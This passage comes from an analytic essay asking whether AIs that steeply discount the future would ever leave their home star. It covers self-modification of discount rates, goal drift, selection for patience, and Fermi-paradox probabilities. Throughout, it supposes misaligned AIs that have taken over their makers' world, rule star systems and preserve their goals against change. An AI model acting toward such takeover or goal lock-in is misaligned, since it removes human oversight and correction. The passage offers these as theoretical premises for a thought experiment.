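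Some hyperbolic discounters would become more patient without any edit. An AI that is unsure how dangerous its situation is may discount by 1/(1 + t) because of that uncertainty, as in Tannira and Bettencourt's calculation. If it survives for s years, it learns that its situation is probably safer than it feared. Updating on this changes its weight on a benefit a further t years away to (1 + s)/(1 + s + t), exactly the weight the edit would have produced, though this AI was consistent from the start.

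Economists often model present-biased discounting with a simpler curve than the hyperbola. The present has a weight of 1, and a benefit t years away has a weight of βδ^t. β is an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate, and δ discounts every year at the same rate. In Rasmusen's example, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.96, so the present and the next three years have weights of 1, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71.

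An AI with these weights would want to remove the penalty from its later selves. From today's perspective, the factor β applies equally to next year and the year after, so it cancels out of any comparison between them. If next year's self applied the penalty again, it would spend resources that today's self wants it to invest. The edit would leave only the constant rate, which is about 4.1% a year with δ = 0.96. That is low enough for a 60-year trip to Proxima but slightly too high for a thousand-year one. A constant rate steep enough to rule out the 60-year trip would still rule it out after the edit.

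In principle, the penalty could delay a launch forever. The cost of launching comes now and the return comes later, so a strongly biased AI might always prefer to launch next year. At a constant rate of 3% and Shulman's ratio, however, β would have to be below about 6 × 10^−15 for this to happen. Even then, editing would prevent the endless delay, because the AI could commit itself now to launching next year.

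Some agents care about the future only up to a fixed distance ahead. In the debate that followed Yudkowsky's post, one reader described an agent that gives full weight to benefits in the next year, half weight to those between one and 100 years away, and none to anything later. If this agent can modify itself, it will want to change the rule so that these periods are counted from the date of the edit rather than from the current date.

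This edit makes expansion less likely. Before the edit, the AI would send a probe to Proxima, since returns begin after 60 years and leave 40 years of output inside the window. Its copies would do the same, each with a fresh window. After the edit, they all share the founder's end date. If probes travel at a tenth of light speed, building takes six years and a signal has to travel back, only the six or so stars within about 8.5 light years can produce returns in time.

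Once the end date has passed, every outcome has a weight of zero, so the AI has no reason to launch anything or maintain itself. It also has no reason beforehand to prevent what happens afterwards, so if it left machines running with instructions to multiply, they could spread into the galaxy.

### Agents that can't bind their later selves

All four results assume that the AI can rewrite its later selves at will. abramdemski also considered the opposite case, in which an agent can't force its later selves to be patient. It might then settle the conflict by accepting that it will discount steeply in the future, just as it does now. People who advise others to live in the present recommend something like this. abramdemski thinks almost any discount factor could be a stable outcome of this process.

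If so, a hyperbolic discounter could end up with a steep constant discount rate, the kind most likely to keep it at home. But judged by the agent's present goals, this is the worse of the two solutions, because it gives up the plans the agent wanted to protect. This outcome seems more likely in a person, who can't rewrite their own brain, than in an AI that controls its own code.

An agent can also plan around its later selves without changing them. Lattimore and Hutter treat the selves as players in a game, each choosing one move and each with its own weights. In their example, the first self can take a reward it values at 8 or pass the choice to the next self. Passing could lead to an outcome the first self values at 9, but the next self weighs the dates differently and would choose one the first self values at only 5, so the first self takes the 8. This method doesn't always give a single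 answer. The agent that waits forever has two stable plans, worth 1/2 and 2/3 to its first self.

An AI that can't edit its own discounting can still commit its later selves by launching a probe, since a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed is hard to call back. A present-biased AI that expects next year's self to waste the energy has an extra reason to launch now. Time-inconsistent preferences therefore need not keep an AI from acting.

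### Whether reflection would count impatience as an error

An AI might also give up its time preference because it decided that the preference was a mistake. Yudkowsky argues that it is one, and compares it to racial discrimination. He rejects the idea that clean water for a poor family matters 5% more in 2008 than it would for a similar family in 2009, though he accepts discounting for interest, forgone returns or the risk of catastrophe.

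He then applies the rate over longer periods. At 5% a year, saving one person from torture today would justify the torture of 168 people a century later. The same rate would have justified burning more than 1.2 billion people alive in 2008 to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600. Yudkowsky suspects that discounting seems acceptable to us mainly because it favours us. If people from the past were still around and counted for more than we do, we would object.

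Robin Hanson took the other side in a post called *For Discount Rates* and in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He has argued that people's behaviour shows how little they care about the far future. He also thought we could see how little people care about their ancestors without a time machine, because many of the dead wanted others to remember and revere them, which the living could do today but mostly don't. In Hanson's view, people at different times want different things, and the sensible response is a deal in which we invest for our descendants and they agree to honour us.

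Another reader defended discounting by arguing that if people will trade $1.05 next year for $1 today, they discount their own future at 5%. This doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because people could accept that trade without any pure time preference if they expected to be richer next year or doubted that the money would arrive.

For human ethics, Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument about pure time preference. Hanson's evidence shows that people neglect the distant future, but people also neglect many things they think they should care about. The Bruno example, however, persuades only someone who already believes that people matter equally whenever they live. An AI that wants paperclips soon can follow the calculation, agree that its preference for having them soon is arbitrary, and still have no reason to change it, since its preference for paperclips is arbitrary too. A deal with a patient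 future self wouldn't persuade it either, because that self could offer nothing that would arrive soon enough.

Reflection could matter more for an AI that learned its values from human writing. Its goals might be a loose mixture of human attitudes, including the view that impatience is a weakness. The language models that researchers have tested already choose fairly moderate discount rates when advising people. If such an AI examined its own steep time preference, it might see a flaw and correct it, much as people do when they start saving for retirement. No one knows how many misaligned AIs would have goals like that.

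Other AIs might not treat discounting as part of their goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, note that designers may add a discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, or because undiscounted sums can be infinite. If an AI understood its own discounting as a computational shortcut, it would have good reason to drop it once it could compute further ahead. The claim that an AI would quickly correct its discounting is most convincing in this case.

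### Unclear and drifting goals

An AI might not know how much it discounts. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its true rate is 100% a year and a 10% chance that it is 1%. If it averages the discount factors for the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, a benefit 60 years away keeps about 5.5% of its value, almost all of it from the 1% rate. That is equivalent to a constant rate of about 4.8%, so the probe to Proxima would easily be worth sending.

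Weitzman's averaging is harder to justify here than it is for survival, because the rules of probability don't determine how an AI should compare two versions of its own goals. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, neither his method nor Gollier's is obviously inferior. Doubt about its goals makes an AI more patient only if it uses Weitzman's method. An AI that used Gollier's, and so compared the two versions at the date of the payoff, would side with the impatient one and stay at home.

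Goals can also change without anyone intending it. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens to the goal-preservation theorem when the agent is slightly imperfect. Their agent may choose options that are worse than the best by up to a small amount ε, as judged at the start. After t steps of self-modification, the expected loss of future value, measured from that later moment, can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

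The first term grows because a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) of its size today, so an enormous later loss can count as only a tiny error now. The second term is the most the agent could lose. Steeper discounting makes the first term grow faster. If ε is a billionth of the maximum value, an AI that discounts at 3% a year has some protection for about 690 years, while one that discounts at a rate of 1 a year has it for only about 21.

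These are worst cases that assume the agent can make any edit at any time, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that real agents would decline so quickly. They also found that a perfect optimiser with the wrong discount factor doesn't drift at all. It discounts more steeply than its designers wanted, but the ability to edit itself doesn't increase the resulting loss. A competent impatient AI could therefore stay impatient indefinitely.

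A less perfect AI's discount rate could drift over time. Suppose the rate starts at 100% a year and falls by one part in a million each year through small mistakes in the AI's rewrites of itself. Each version would notice little difference between its own plans and those of its successor a year later. After about 545,000 years, the rate would be below 58%, and a probe to Proxima would be worth sending. The rate could just as easily drift upward, and nothing in the theorem makes a fall more likely. But if the rate moves both up and down, it only has to fall below the threshold once for the AI to launch a probe. If the colony inherits the lower rate, it can then launch its own probes, even if the rate at home rises again.

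An AI can guard against this with little effort. Each version cares about the next year or two, so it has reason to make sure its immediate successor shares its goals, and error-correcting codes can keep a stored discount function exact for a very long time. The danger comes mainly from translating old goals into a new design, which an AI would have little need to do once it had finished improving itself.

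Self-modification therefore seems to remove impatience that depends on how close a benefit is to the present, but to leave a steep constant discount rate in place. A short look-ahead window also survives, but as an end date after which the AI cares about nothing. The impatient AIs that could edit themselves but are most likely to stay at home for billions of years are those whose goals include a constant discount rate above about 58% a year, provided they copy that rate faithfully and no more patient competitor replaces them.

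## Whether patient agents displace impatient ones

An AI could keep a steep discount rate through every rewrite of its code and still lose its resources to a rival that saves more. Patient agents might also leave more copies of themselves, or reach unsettled stars first. Economists and biologists have modelled all three kinds of competition, and the models mostly favour patience. But these results assume that rivals exist and that the differences between them last.

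### Getting rich by waiting

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey considered a society whose members discount the future at different rates. He conjectured that it would divide into two classes, with the thrifty living in plenty and everyone else at subsistence level. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. Households in his model earn wages and can save, but they can't borrow against future wages. In the long run the household with the lowest discount rate owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

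Suppose two agents earn the same return r on their wealth, and each gets logarithmic utility from its yearly spending, so that every doubling of spending adds the same utility. Each agent then spends a fixed share of its wealth every year, equal to its discount rate ρ, whatever the return is, so its wealth grows at r − ρ. If one agent discounts at 3% and the other at 0.1%, the second agent's wealth grows 2.9 percentage points a year faster.

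If the patient agent starts with a millionth of its rival's wealth, it catches up when e^(0.029t) = 10^6, which takes about 476 years. The return r cancels out, so this time is the same in a booming economy as in a stagnant one. The next table gives the catch-up time against rivals with other discount rates.

| Rival's discount rate | Years to draw level from a millionth | Years to draw level from a billionth |
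|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,535 | 2,303 |
| 3% | 476 | 715 |
| 10% | 140 | 209 |
| 58% | 24 | 36 |
| 490% | 2.8 | 4.2 |

An AI just impatient enough to refuse a 60-year trip to Proxima would fall behind in 24 years, long before the probe could have produced any return. Competition through saving therefore works fastest against the agents that would stay at home. These times assume that utility is logarithmic in spending. They double if marginal utility falls faster, with the inverse square of spending.

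Impatient agents lose their wealth to patient ones through voluntary trade. An agent with an annual discount rate of 58% values a star's endless output at about 1.7 years of that output, while an agent with a rate of 0.1% values it at a thousand years. If the two can trade, almost any price between those figures satisfies both, and the patient agent ends up with the star.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley added risk to this sort of model. *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997) reports that their 1992 paper found that competition among investors selects for logarithmic utility, the least possible discounting and the most accurate beliefs. Their later paper covers complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. According to its abstract, quoted in *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences* (Hanson 2003), only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in such markets.

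Accurate beliefs can make up for some impatience. Suppose a fair coin decides each year which of two assets pays, and a patient investor with logarithmic utility thinks heads has a 60% chance. Compared with an investor who knows the true odds, it loses about 2% of its wealth a year, as though its discount rate were 2 percentage points higher. If its actual discount rate were 0.1%, it would still outgrow a well-informed investor with a 3% rate, but not if it thought heads had a 65% chance. It would lose to a well-informed investor with a 58% rate only if it put the chance of heads above 91%.

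Blume and Easley found that these conclusions may fail in incomplete markets. Markets between stars would probably be very incomplete, because a buyer light years away could not easily make a seller hand over a star, and an impatient seller would want payment long before it could arrive. Becker's model is closer to this situation, because his impatient households can't sell their future wages and so always keep receiving them. An AI that can't sell its star's future output would likewise keep receiving it, however little it saved.

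Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection has affected people. Interest rates have been falling for centuries, and Stefanski and Trew (2022), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, attribute much of the fall to natural selection for patience. They point out that people differ in patience and that it passes from one generation to the next. But this trend has taken centuries, whereas an AI might take over its makers' world in a few years.

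### When saving is not safe

A patient agent benefits from saving only if it can keep its savings. If rivals seized an extra 2.9% of its wealth each year and left the 3% discounter alone, the two would grow at the same pace. To cancel its advantage over a 58% discounter, rivals would have to seize more than half of its wealth every year.

In a war that lasts six months, an AI that puts everything into weapons may beat one that is building for the next century. Conquest also brings returns quickly enough to attract an impatient agent. At an annual discount rate of 58%, a prize six months away keeps about three quarters of its value. The patient AI can anticipate the attack and arm itself too, and it has more reason to, since it cares more about everything it would lose afterwards. But if it underestimates the danger, whoever defeats it will take its savings.

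Selection for patience also depends on how long the competition lasts. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson notes that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can be fairly sure of surviving another year, but less sure of surviving for decades. Similarly, a short struggle selects only for agents that take good care of the near future. An AI that won control of its star system within two years could have almost any attitude to later years, because selection for patience would have had very little time to act before its rivals were gone.

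### What evolution does to impatience

Natural selection can favour patience without any market. In 1994 the anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, asked which discount rate would leave a person's genes best represented in later generations. Suppose a gene leads a mother to give up a little of her own chance of survival so that her daughter will have a better chance a generation later, at the same age. The daughter has only a one-in-two chance of inheriting the gene from her, so the gene spreads only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother loses. The favoured discount rate is

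−(ln h)/G + g,

where h is the chance that the heir carries the gene, G is the length of a generation in years and g is the yearly growth rate of the population. With h = 1/2 the first term becomes (ln 2)/G. For a generation of 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906, that is 2.4% a year. Human numbers hardly grew for most of prehistory, so g adds almost nothing.

The favoured rate also varies with age. In a calculation based on birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, a 20-year-old woman should discount at about 5.9% a year over the next five years, and at an average of 3.2% over the next twenty. For delays of more than 50 years, people of all ages should discount at roughly 2%.

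Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment with the same title, argue that Rogers's interest-rate prediction does not follow. If a 20-year-old mother saves for her newborn daughter, the daughter benefits 20 years later, when she reaches her mother's present age. For a 30-year-old mother, the wait is 30 years. If the value halves over each period, the yearly rates are 3.5% and 2.3%, and a single market interest rate can't match both. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, found that sexual reproduction may well make people more patient.

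This dispute hardly matters for an AI that makes exact copies of itself. Its heir is certain to share its goals, so h = 1 and the disputed term is zero. Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart had already studied that case in 1990. As Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving*, they found that selection favours the savings rate that gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption. The discount rate then equals the population's long-run growth rate, which they put between zero and a few per cent a year.

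Mortality can also raise the rate. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that when each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's, selection favours discounting at the population growth rate plus the death rate. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev give the reasoning for two periods. If the population grows by a factor λ each period, a child born now is replaced by an average of λ descendants in the next period, so a child born later counts for 1/λ as much. The parent survives to have that later child only with probability p, so the later child's weight is p/λ. With 3% growth and a 1% death rate, the discount rate would be about 4% a year.

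The death rate matters less when someone else can inherit the benefit. Rogers found that his discount rates barely changed whether life expectancy was 20 years or 80. In a 1997 message, Hanson made the general point that evolution does not select against an individual's death if its replacement has the same inherited traits. A star settled by one copy of an AI can pass to another copy, so the frequent loss of individual copies would not by itself make a lineage impatient.

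### Why people are less patient than the models predict

People discount more steeply than these models imply. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev cite estimates that the yearly death rate among hunter-gatherers runs from 1% for 10-year-olds to 4% for 60-year-olds. In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins (2013) puts the typical predicted discount rate at about 2% a year and measured rates at 10% or more.

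Disasters that strike everyone at once may explain part of the gap. Collins imagines a population in which one coin toss per generation decides whether everyone has two children or none. The expected population stays constant, but any population that survives has doubled every generation, so evolution should fit people's discount rates to that doubling. Real populations may have grown steadily between droughts and famines, in which case selection would have favoured a discount rate closer to their growth in good years than to their average growth.

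Even if the models are wrong by a factor of five, 10% a year is far too low to rule out a 60-year probe. The larger problem is that competition has produced very little long-term behaviour, as Hanson grants in *Long Views Are Coming*. Organisms, genes and cultures have always competed to shape the distant future, yet nearly everything they do concerns the near term. Farmers could plan a year ahead only after a great deal of cultural selection, and today's organisations plan only modestly, and only a few years ahead. Machine learning systems selected by game outcomes also tend to win by reacting well to the current position.

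Hanson expects agents with long views to dominate eventually, because he thinks they don't already do so mainly because planning far ahead is hard. If that is right, a superintelligence should have much less trouble. Still, the historical record is a good reason not to assume that selection produces patience quickly, since billions of years of evolution on Earth have mostly produced organisms that act on reflex.

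Short-term drives can also lead an agent to act as a patient one would. Hanson observed on the Extropian list in 1997 that children spend almost all their time learning skills that are useful later, without needing to look far ahead. They only have to make choices that turn out to benefit them. An AI that emerged from a long period of competition might similarly have an immediate urge to build and launch probes, and it would then expand even if it gave no thought to the next thousand years.

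### What copies have to inherit

Patience spreads only if the successors of patient agents are patient too. In the same message, Hanson applied Rogers's reasoning to ideas that compete for human hosts. If an idea has only a 10% chance of reaching a potential future host, selection makes it even more short-sighted than a gene with a 50% chance.

If AIs pass on their goals unreliably, selection could favour a very steep discount rate. Suppose a new model replaces the old one every year and has an even chance of sharing its goals. With h = 1/2 and G = 1, Rogers's formula gives 69% a year, steep enough to rule out the trip to Proxima. Any chance of inheritance below 56% would also rule it out. An AI whose makers keep retraining or replacing it could face odds this low. Once it copies itself, however, it has strong reasons to preserve its goals, and at 99.9% reliability the formula gives only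 0.1% per generation.

Hanson expected this change. Organisms mix their genes partly to share useful information. Once agents can share information by other means, he argued in *Evolved Preferences*, the longer horizon of asexual reproduction should win, producing "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". Peter McCluskey replied that DNA has always been able to reproduce asexually, and that sexual reproduction evolved despite its disadvantages because it helps organisms adapt. The objection has some force for evolving organisms. But an AI could copy a rival's engine design without adopting any of its goals, and so get much of the benefit of mixing while passing on just as much of what it values.

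### Discount rates that follow growth

Selection may favour different discount rates at different times. Hanson argued in another message that interest rates should track growth rates, and that competition should push growth as high as possible. In Ellery's plan for lunar factories, the number of machines triples every six months, a growth rate of about 220% a year. In a population growing that fast, an agent that accepted a much lower return would soon make up a negligible share of the total.

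An agent can reject slow investments during the boom without being impatient in the ordinary sense. If it cares only about how many copies it will have in a million years, it would still reject them, because its resources do more for that goal if they multiply first. An agent with a built-in time preference of 220% a year might make many of the same choices. Their choices differ once growth slows, because the patient agent accepts the lower returns then available while the impatient one still refuses them. In the logarithmic model, an agent that discounts at 3% a year and starts with a millionth of the wealth of one that discounts at 220% would overtake it in a little over six years.

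An agent with no pure time preference still discounts resources at the rate at which it can make them grow. This reconciles two of Hanson's predictions that seem to conflict. In 2003 he took Blume and Easley's result to suggest that our descendants will not discount future consumption at all, while in earlier messages he predicted that discount rates would follow growth.

Rogers thought human time preferences would adjust to changes in growth very slowly. Genes take many generations to change, so the relevant growth rate is an average over a long stretch of prehistory, and a few centuries of rapid growth make little difference. A population of AIs could similarly keep discounting the future steeply after a boom ended. This would then continue until more patient agents displaced those AIs, or indefinitely if there were none.

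Growth has to slow eventually, because settlers can't travel faster than light and, as *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes, each of them takes up space. If settlers spread at a constant speed through evenly scattered stars, the volume they hold grows as t³, where t is the number of years since they set out. The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the total, or 3t²/t³ = 3/t. After a century it is 3% a year, after a thousand years 0.3%, and after a million years 0.0003%.

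For an agent whose discount rate follows this growth, the weight at date s on a benefit at a later date t is

exp(−∫ 3/u du, from u = s to t) = (s/t)³.

Total resources grow as t³, and the weight exactly cancels this growth, so a given share of everything settled counts equally at every date. The agent also keeps to its plans, because its discount rate depends only on the date.

A century into the expansion, the growth-tracking agent discounts at 3%, the same rate as an ordinary investor. The investor's rate stays constant, which gives a benefit a million years away a weight of e^(−30,000), while the growth-tracking agent gives it a weight of about one in a trillion. At Shulman's ratio of yearly return to cost, the growth-tracking agent would value a star that starts to yield in a million years and never stops at about half a billion times the cost of the launch.

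Once the settled region is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick, it grows roughly as t², so its growth rate is about 2/t. The growth term disappears once no stars are left to settle, and also for an AI that has finished building around its own star and never leaves. In either case, growth could not sustain a steep discount rate.

### The race at the frontier

Competition for unsettled stars rewards fast expansion, which is slightly different from patience. In Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, independent colonies have varied values, and an unsettled star belongs to whoever gets there first. After enough time, the colonists at the leading edge will be those whose way of life carries them outwards fastest.

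Hanson concludes that at a stable edge of expansion, only one of all the probes launched from a star survives, on average, to settle another. If colonies at the edge usually left more than one successful daughter colony each, some could give up a little of this growth by launching earlier or flying further, and would pull ahead of the rest. This would continue until they had no more growth to give up.

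Colonists at the edge would also put enormous resources into sturdier craft. If a probe faces a constant chance of destruction per light year, halving that chance raises its probability of survival to the square root of what it was. If one ordinary probe in a trillion would arrive, one sturdier probe in a million would. The colony would be willing to build a million sturdier probes instead of a trillion ordinary ones, even if each took a million times the resources.

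A colony that saves material for a million-year project loses its place in the race to one that turns the material into probes. In the model, each year of delay reduces the value of landing at a given place by the rate at which the colony's resources were growing when it launched. If they were growing at 5% a year, landing a year later is worth about 5% less. Hanson expects colonists left far behind the edge to hurry after it too, and suggests that collecting most of a star's light might take too long to interest them.

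But this kind of impatience speeds up expansion. The colonists discount returns that stay in one place because they are eager to reach the next star. A frontier full of such colonists would leave few untouched stars for anyone else, and their impatience does not support the idea of an AI that never leaves home.

Patient agents aren't necessarily displaced either. They can spread as fast as the most reckless colonists and begin their long-term projects at each star once the edge of expansion is too far away for that star to affect it. The instructions to do so would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. The agents would need enough foresight to delay what they want, and their copies would have to remember why they were expanding quickly. Sandberg suggested in 1997 that selection would differ across an expanding civilisation for this reason, with rapid growth favoured near its edges.

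The race depends on a lack of coordination. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the character of our descendants on the frontier would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. A single AI could prevent a race among its copies by giving them the same goals and agreed territories. Selection at the frontier also can't turn an AI that has never left home into a coloniser, because no frontier exists until somebody launches.

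### An AI without rivals

All of these models lose their force when one AI controls everything. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competition from deciding the future:

- a world government that bans practices which give its users an advantage
- coordination strong enough for separate powers to enforce such bans together
- a large advantage for defence over attack, so that local rulers can ignore their rivals

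Assadi writes about humanity, but an AI that rules its star system without opposition meets the first condition more completely than any human government could. He also expects that advanced AI could keep its values fixed, since it need not age or die and might be able to restore an earlier version of itself if its goals drifted. An impatient AI in this position has no competing lineage and no market in which it could lose its wealth.

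Selection might still act inside the AI. In the 1996 exchange, Hanson and Sandberg doubted that a mind spread across a solar system would have only one set of values. Suppose that the AI divides its resources among parts that can save and trade, and that a few of them discount at 0.1% a year while the rest discount at 58%. If the patient parts begin with a millionth of the resources, they will hold half after 24 years. The impatient parts would give up very little today to prevent this, because they give a loss 24 years away only about a millionth of the weight of a loss today.

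The patient parts would not need to grow. A millionth of the Sun's output would power about two billion of Shulman's launches every year, and a single launch would be enough if the colony could build further probes. The majority has no strong reason to forbid it, because the launch uses resources that the majority does not own and the colony could not threaten the majority for decades. An AI that stays at home must therefore be the undisputed ruler of its system and contain no part that is both patient and free to act.

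Such uniformity seems achievable. An impatient AI has a short-term reason to control its parts, since a part with different goals might misuse resources this year. It can give every part the same goals, check copies against one another and assign resources centrally without letting any part accumulate them. Selection then has no inherited differences to act on, however much time passes. If the AI is careless and one part in a billion turns out patient, saving could let the patient parts match the impatient ones' resources in 36 years, well within the 60-year payoff lag.

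Copies at other stars would be harder to control, but an AI with a rate above 58% would never make the first one, so its rivals would have to come from elsewhere. Assadi mentions Lukas Finnveden's point that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. A patient AI 10,000 light years away, expanding at 5% of the speed of light, would arrive after 200,000 years. That is thousands of times longer than competition between savers in a single system would take, but short compared with the age of the galaxy.

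A patient AI that reaches an occupied star might not be able to take it. The owner would have held the star for a very long time and could have surrounded it with weapons, if it had thought them worth building. An AI that cares only about the next year or two would have little reason to prepare for an invasion thousands of years away, and might begin only when it saw the probes coming. But if defence is much easier than attack at interstellar distances, even late preparations could be enough. The impatient AI would then keep its own star while patient ones took all the others.

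## How much of the empty sky discounting can explain

If an AI is too impatient to leave its home star, its impatience explains why the neighbouring stars are untouched, but not why the whole sky looks empty. The sky would look empty only if every AI that has ever arisen within reach of us had stayed at home or escaped notice. The likelihood of that depends on how many AIs there have been and how much they have in common.

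### The odds that every AI stays at home

Suppose that N AIs have each won control of a star system, and that each has an independent chance p of being patient enough to start a wave of expansion. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)^N.

If there have been 1,000 AIs and each had a 99% chance of being too impatient to expand, the chance that none expanded is only about 4 in 100,000. For at least an even chance of silence, each AI's chance of expanding must be below about 0.0007, or one in 1,400. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make the same point about self-destruction in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*: if only 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, most of the puzzle would remain.

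In the 1996 exchange over Clemmensen's idea, Hanson said that even if only one star system in ten cared about seeing distant places up close, that would still leave "a ten to the twenty filter" to explain. By the same arithmetic, impatience in nine AIs out of ten would explain one factor of ten and leave another twenty factors of ten unexplained. Shulman thought impatience implausible as a major explanation because it would require extreme convergence across civilisations.

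The chance p also has to cover an AI's whole history. An AI that starts out impatient may later rewrite itself badly, drift towards patience or lose control of one patient part. If 1,000 AIs have each existed for a billion years, their histories add up to 10^12 AI-years. For an even chance that none has become patient and the sky is still silent, the yearly chance that an impatient AI becomes patient must be below about 7 × 10^−13.

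Impatience can still make a modest difference. If every AI expanded, a galaxy that looks empty would probably never have contained one. If only one in 100 expands, the galaxy could have contained about 70 and still have an even chance of looking empty. AIs that didn't expand would be hard to see from far away. Even if collectors completely surrounded 1,000 stars, they would dim a galaxy of 100 billion stars by only one part in 100 million. In our own galaxy, the nearest of those 1,000 stars would probably be more than a thousand light years away.

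### AIs in other galaxies

The count should also include AIs in other galaxies, if their probes could have arrived by now. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many galaxies that adds, allowing for the expansion of the universe. At half the speed of light, probes launched two billion years ago could have reached us from 2.57 million galaxies. At 99% of light speed, probes launched five billion years ago could have reached us from 388 million.

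| AIs that could have reached us | N | Highest p for an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in our galaxy | 10 | 0.067 |
| A thousand in our galaxy | 1,000 | 6.9 × 10^−4 |
| One in each galaxy within reach at half light speed | 2.57 million | 2.7 × 10^−7 |
| One in each galaxy within reach at 99% of light speed | 388 million | 1.8 × 10^−9 |
| A thousand in each of those 388 million galaxies | 388 billion | 1.8 × 10^−12 |

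*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, by the astronomer David Kipping, reaches similarly small numbers with a model of the whole universe. Each galaxy has a constant chance per year of starting a wave of probes, which spreads from galaxy to galaxy at a fixed speed. If X is the average number of waves that would have reached a given galaxy by today, the share of galaxies still untouched is e^(−X). Half are untouched when X is 0.69 and one in a thousand when X is 6.9, so a tenfold rise in the rate at which waves start is enough to take the share of galaxies reached from half to almost all.

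If about one galaxy in a million had started a wave of expansion at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full by now, assuming that waves could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If they could begin only after 7.3 billion years, Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives the threshold as one galaxy in 240,000. For waves that travel near light speed, one galaxy in a billion is enough.

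However, an AI must be much more patient to cross between galaxies than to cross between stars. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe at half the speed of light would take five million years to reach it. With Shulman's ratio of return to cost, the trip is worth making only at a constant discount rate below about 0.001% a year. An AI that discounts at 3% could fill its own galaxy by short hops and then stop at the edge, because it can't cross the gap between galaxies that way. An AI whose discount rate falls with delay could still cross. In the last three rows of the table, p is therefore the chance that an AI has this much rarer kind of patience. Impatience explains the lack of visitors from other galaxies far better than it explains the lack of visitors from our own.

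A wave of expansion that stopped at the edge of its galaxy might still be visible from here. Ivliev cites the G-HAT survey, which found no obvious case of a galaxy where machinery had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. If expanding AIs usually capture most of a galaxy's light, no AI with even ordinary patience seems to have spread far in any of the surveyed galaxies either.

Our untouched planet is weaker evidence. If a patient AI had taken the Earth apart a billion years ago, nobody would be here, so any observers like us will find their own planet intact however rare intact planets are. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering discusses rules of reasoning that go further and give more weight to theories on which many observers are in our position. Such rules favour a Great Filter that acts after civilisations reach our stage, because more civilisations would then get that far.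 An AI that discounts steeply could be such a filter, unlike one that expands.

### If the AIs are not independent

The best objection to this arithmetic is that the AIs may not be independent. If similar training or the same laws of physics make every AI impatient, having more AIs does not make a patient one more likely. Kipping's model does not cover this possibility because it treats the starts of different waves as independent.

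Suppose there is a 10% chance that some common cause makes every AI too impatient to expand, and a 90% chance that no such cause exists and each AI has an even chance of expanding. Then

chance of silence = 0.1 × 1^N + 0.9 × 0.5^N.

The average AI has a 45% chance of expanding. If 1,000 AIs each had that chance independently, the probability of silence would be 0.55^1,000, or about 10^−260. With the common cause, the probability is 10%. The next table adds a case where one AI in 1,000 escapes the common cause.

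| Number of AIs | Independent | Perfect common cause | Leaky common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 10^−260 | 0.100 | 0.037 |
| 1 million | 10^−260,000 | 0.100 | 10^−436 |

Correlation among AIs makes universal impatience much less improbable, but the explanation still requires every AI to be impatient. A cause that made 99.9% of a million AIs impatient would leave about 1,000 patient ones, so it would not explain the empty sky.

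Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use the same mathematics to explain the empty sky without assuming impatient AIs. In their toy example, the probability that a star produces intelligent life is the product of nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^−44. If each factor could instead lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%. This is because the factors are the same for every star, so a few low values make intelligent life rare everywhere.

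We therefore can't tell from silence whether the galaxy contains impatient AIs or none at all. Sandberg and colleagues also recombined published estimates of the factors that determine the number of detectable civilisations. In 30% of the results, the expected number in our galaxy was below one. Suppose we take 30% as the chance that no AI has ever arisen here, and assume that otherwise 1,000 have. If there is a 10% chance that a common cause makes all of them impatient, the total probability of silence is 37%, including 7 points from shared impatience. Given silence, the chance that impatience explains it is then about 19%. If the chance of a common cause is only 1%, that falls to about 2%.

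### What could make every AI impatient

Nobody has a good estimate of the chance of a common cause. The 10% in the example looks high, because the cause would have to produce a constant discount rate above 58% a year that survives self-modification and competition.

Training is a weak explanation for why AIs from different civilisations would all discount the future steeply. Language models from different companies have fairly similar discount rates, but this may only be because they all learned from human writing, which an AI at another star would never have seen. The evidence for a more general tendency would be stronger if systems with very different training data and methods all settled on the same steep rate for their own resources, and kept it as they became more capable.

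Physics is a better candidate for a universal cause of discounting because it is the same everywhere. For example, any fast computer would run through many steps while waiting for returns from another star, but an AI that dislikes the wait can pause itself. A proof that any efficient computer must discount above some minimum rate would settle the matter, but none seems to exist. Astronomers could also find indirect evidence if they saw several stars surrounded by energy collectors, far apart and with untouched stars between them. This would suggest separate civilizations that stayed home, because an expanding one would have taken the nearest stars first.

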